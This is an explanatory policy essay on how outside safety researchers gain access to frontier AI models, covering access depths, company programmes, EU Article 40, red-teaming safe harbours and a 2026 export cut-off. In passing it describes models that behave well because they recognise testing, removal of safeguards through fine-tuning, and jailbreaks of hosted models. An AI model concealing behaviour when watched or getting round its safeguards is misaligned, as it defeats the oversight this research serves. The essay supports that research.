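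The depression model falls between these cases. The hospital's recordings are unique, so keeping them on its own servers protects its patients no matter how many similar models appear. Withholding the model protects job applicants for a shorter time, because another company, such as Kintsugi, can record other people, train its own model and publish it.

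## What this means for safety researchers who need special access

Withholding a model also shuts out people who want to find out whether it is safe. A researcher who studies whether a model hides its abilities, or how easily someone could remove its safeguards, usually needs more access than an ordinary customer gets. Publishing the weights meets most of these needs but ends any control over what people use the model for. The alternative is to give some researchers special access under conditions.

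### What the research requires

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an outside evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. The developer may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around the model. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal state and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can also read and change all the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They can also see its gradients, which measure how a change to each weight would alter the output.

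When a hosted model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Testing a helpful-only version with the filters off shows whether the model has the knowledge. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss.

Activations are useful when the model's answers may be misleading. A model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates it had measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers with access to activations can look for internal patterns associated with lying or honesty, and don't have to rely on what the model writes.

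Some safety research is about users. To learn whether people let AI handle serious decisions for them, a researcher needs logs of real conversations.

| What researchers need | What it is for | Does an open-weight model provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Looking for hidden knowledge or deception | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Testing how easily safeguards come off | Yes, though some licences may forbid the test |
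| A version with fewer safeguards | Telling inability from refusal | Usually, because users can train refusals away |
| The same model years later | Repeating an experiment | Yes |
| Training data and earlier versions | Finding out where a behaviour came from | Only if the developer publishes them |
| The filters and monitoring around a hosted model | Testing the safeguards that customers meet | No |
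| Logs of use | Studying what people do with the model | No |

### What open models cannot replace

Researchers can do much of their work on open-weight models without asking permission, but they can't use one to show whether a particular closed model is ready for release. Because closed models are several months ahead, new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in models whose weights outsiders can't examine. Researchers who built a lie detector from an open model's activations would have to test and adjust it again for a closed model, using activations that only that model's developer has.

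Open models are also a poor source of evidence about use, because people run them privately and nobody collects the logs. Researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, but its users lean towards casual and creative requests. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked well when outside researchers first tried them on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

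### Permission for a copy or for a project

If a developer sends a university the weights of a helpful-only model under a contract that allows only safety research, that limit works only while the university keeps the weights private. Meta and Mistral both gave weights to people they had chosen, and the weights leaked.

The developer could instead keep the weights and let three named members of the laboratory run an agreed set of experiments on its own servers for six months. It could check who was working, compare the logs with the plan and close the accounts when the project ended or someone changed jobs. The researchers would have no copy of the model to pass on, but the developer would still have to trust them to some extent, because they might learn how to get past a safeguard and tell somebody.

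| Arrangement | What researchers gain | What can leak | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with research features | Versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning and, if the developer builds the tools, activations | Weaknesses in the safeguards, details of the model's design, a stolen account | Yes |
| Work inside the company or a government institute | Potentially everything, including training data and talks with the people who built the model | What people remember or carry out | Yes, except for what they have learned |
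| Weights under contract | Full control on their own machines, and a copy that does not change | The whole model | Only if nobody has kept or passed on a copy |
| Open release | The same, for everyone | Everything is already public | No |

Giving researchers the weights of a strong closed model under contract is hard to justify, since hosted access can supply most of the same research tools without the risk of losing control of the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that an API can let evaluators work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They acknowledge that building and supervising this access takes staff time at the company.

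Hosted access can still reveal secrets. For example, an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. These include model theft, stolen passwords and "access persistence", when an evaluator's account keeps working after the evaluation has finished. The researchers recommend ordinary computer security measures, such as giving each person only the access their task needs and setting an end date. Google, one of the companies that outsiders want to examine, helped pay for the project.

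### What companies offer academics

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, for research on responsible deployment and the risks of AI. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a research organisation or a non-profit that does research, and must live in a country where OpenAI sells its API. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and researchers who move to another university must apply again. As of May 2025, Anthropic also gave free credits for work on safety and alignment (making models act as their developers and users intend), but did not give access to unreleased models.

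These programmes pay for ordinary use. OpenAI's credits work only with its publicly available models, and its usage policies still apply. The credits help a doctoral student with no budget, but not a researcher who wants to read activations or test a helpful-only version.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes safeguards for people who use Claude for security work, not for people who want to study Claude. A university can apply, but for the Red Team tier an in-house team must present evidence such as the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a security certificate or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for a year. Few academic laboratories have any of these. In October 2026 Anthropic also warned that reviews for this tier were taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

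Anthropic's experiment with usage logs gave outside researchers information that no open model could provide. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw the categories and their sizes but not the conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people were giving Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

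Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic could check the results for privacy risks to users, its own confidential information, inaccuracies, and details that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study, mostly because they described how users had got around safeguards. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the results, and they could not.

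The pilot left out business customers and people who use Claude through the API, so the findings may not hold for work inside companies. Because nobody could read the underlying conversations, errors were hard to spot, and the partners could not refine their questions over several weeks as Anthropic's own staff do. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it.

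### Evaluators before a release

Specialist evaluators get more access to unreleased models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Companies are more willing to give a government institute access because it can protect their secrets under its own security rules. But the government sets the institute's priorities. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, so a researcher studying, say, a chatbot's effect on depressed teenagers would probably have to get access some other way.

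The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a higher standard for external testing than companies have usually met. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards.

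The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail. Failing to find a dangerous ability in a week is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it. Evaluators also have to take some things on trust. OpenAI, for example, assured METR in writing that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but did not give METR those results to check.

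In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on risk assessment, a category that includes outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the best grade, a C+, and four developers failed.

### Vetted researchers under Article 40

For research on online platforms, EU law already stops the company from choosing the researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" obtain data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, by the law firm RPC, lists illegal content, health misinformation and effects on minors as examples of these risks.

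Every member state has an independent regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. As the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain, researchers may apply to the one in their own country, but the one where the platform is established decides whether to request the data. Under Article 40, applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
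- disclose who funds the research
- show that they need the data and can keep it secure
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to provide the data. The permission belongs to a person and a project, and the regulator can end it if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

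The scheme has been slow to start. Regulators began taking applications on 29 October 2025, and *EU's platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the following February that they were beginning to assess the first wave. In May, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) described a meeting with platforms to prepare the first requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed* so that others could learn from it. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is especially important because many platforms have their European headquarters there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check first whether publicly accessible data would meet their needs.

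Article 40 covers platforms' data and does not give anyone a right to examine an AI model's internals. Legislators could use the same structure for models. For instance, the European Commission's AI Office could decide who may study a helpful-only version on the developer's servers. Judging by the first seven months, such a scheme would suit long studies much better than tests in the weeks before a release.

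### Safe harbours

Many researchers only want to test a company's public product without losing their accounts or being sued. Their work can look just like misuse, because finding out whether a chatbot will write a threatening letter means asking for one. Deliberately testing for weaknesses in this way is called red teaming.

Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that companies' terms of service discourage safety research, and that some researchers fear suspension or legal action for doing it or publishing the results. They proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue over good-faith safety research, and a technical safe harbour, protecting such researchers from account suspension. In return, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, researchers would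 have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. This matters little for the legal promise, because a court or a company can look at what the person did, such as whether they reported the flaw or exploited it. It is a bigger problem for account suspensions, because automated systems act within minutes based on the requests alone. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted third parties such as universities vouch for researchers. That would reduce the company's influence over who gets protection but do little for people who work alone.

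A company also can't promise that a prosecutor won't act. Partly for that reason, the Federation of American Scientists has called on Congress to protect independent safety research.

Adoption has been partial. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard agreement that authorises good-faith testing of AI systems and gives testers legal protection (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The agreement applies only to organisations that adopt it. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal, but an appeal doesn't protect them from being suspended in the first place.

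### The protest against the June 2026 cut-off

Security researchers lost access for a different reason in June 2026, when a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Two days later, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security.

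The letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories said other models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could already do what the jailbreak that led to the order made possible. They asked the government to lift the order and to conduct future risk assessments through an open, scientific process.

AI Village, a group that has run public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft the letter. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), the group argued that determined attackers can get past the safeguards of any language model, so no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance. It added that many of the independent developers who use these models to fix software are not American citizens.

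Some opponents of the order also criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, criticised signatories who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said the letter contradicted itself, and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. The critics found a real weakness in the letter, because a model that is not uniquely good should not be very hard to replace, but the signatories' case for a better process does not depend on how good the model is.

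The order may also discourage researchers from telling the government about jailbreaks, because a reported jailbreak led to it. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, because companies and governments have not agreed on one.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

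Most schemes judge a researcher's purpose by their institution. OpenAI and Article 40 both require an affiliation, which is easy to check and makes someone responsible for the researcher's conduct. But this excludes independent researchers, who find many serious computer security flaws. Providers can also verify individuals, as Anthropic does for its lowest cybersecurity tier, using an identity document and a record of their work.

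Nationality is a much weaker guide to what somebody intends, as the June directive showed, but some companies also use it or a person's location. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* describes credits of up to $20,000 a month for scientists, which are closed to applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran. Such rules reflect a reasonable concern that a government may be able to force a laboratory under its control to hand over what it has. But that risk depends on where the researcher works and what access they have. An Iranian doctoral student at Oxford who runs approved experiments on a provider's servers poses little risk, because the student has no copy to hand over.

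A researcher's employer is more relevant. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer could lose its next contract over a harsh report. Requiring researchers to disclose their funding, as Article 40 does, addresses both problems better than a ban would.

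### When the company chooses its critics

For its study of usage logs, Anthropic picked three groups with expertise it lacked. It also says it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. This is a sensible way to try something new, but a company under investigation shouldn't choose its investigators this way. Anthropic might never have asked a group that had harshly criticized it in public, and readers of the published results couldn't tell that such a group was missing.

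Freedom to publish solves only part of the problem. Longpre and colleagues objected that company access programmes represent too little of the research community, are underfunded and are not independent of corporate incentives. Anthropic's contract addresses some of these objections for the groups Anthropic chose. It still let Anthropic decide which data to release, and a company could interpret "confidential information" broadly enough to cover a great deal.

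One remedy is for the company to pay and someone else to choose the researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. But funding alone doesn't give researchers access to a closed model, so a public body would also need a say over access, as regulators have under Article 40. Companies could take a smaller step now by publishing their selection criteria, how many applicants they refuse, and why.

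### Researchers' own hazardous data and models

Safety researchers produce dangerous material themselves. They collect hazardous questions, train models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior, and document ways to bypass safeguards. Other scientists need some of this material to check their results, so the researchers face the same choice about release as the developers whose models they study.

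*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to a system should narrow as its capability and potential for harm grow. It also warns against using fears about the strongest systems to justify restricting those that pose little risk. A small model trained to lie in a card game poses little risk, so its makers should publish it openly.

A useful test for restricting a file is how much it would add to what an attacker can already get. The studies of filtered training data suggested that good training material is harder to get than computing power. A cleaned and labelled collection of text on dangerous viruses is therefore worth restricting even if every document in it is public, because the sorting is the hard part. The case for restricting an open-weight model with its refusals removed is weaker. Many people can make one cheaply, so requiring a request form protects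 little, but a strong model with new dangerous knowledge trained into it should not be posted online.

How much to publish about a jailbreak depends partly on whether anyone can fix the model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can tell the provider, wait for the fix and then publish the details. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so there is a case for publishing how often an attack works but leaving out the exact prompts if they would help with serious harm. In its usage study, Anthropic similarly reported what people had tried to do but withheld how they got past the safeguards.

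Sharing files only on request offers little protection if the researcher then emails them, because every recipient has a copy that can leak. A dataset of hazardous test questions can stay on a university's server instead. Other groups could submit a model for testing and get back its scores, and developers could not train on the questions because they would never see them. Models can stay on a server too, but hosting them costs more, and a small laboratory may need its university or a public institute to do it. That institution could also keep handling requests after the doctoral student who used to answer them has graduated.
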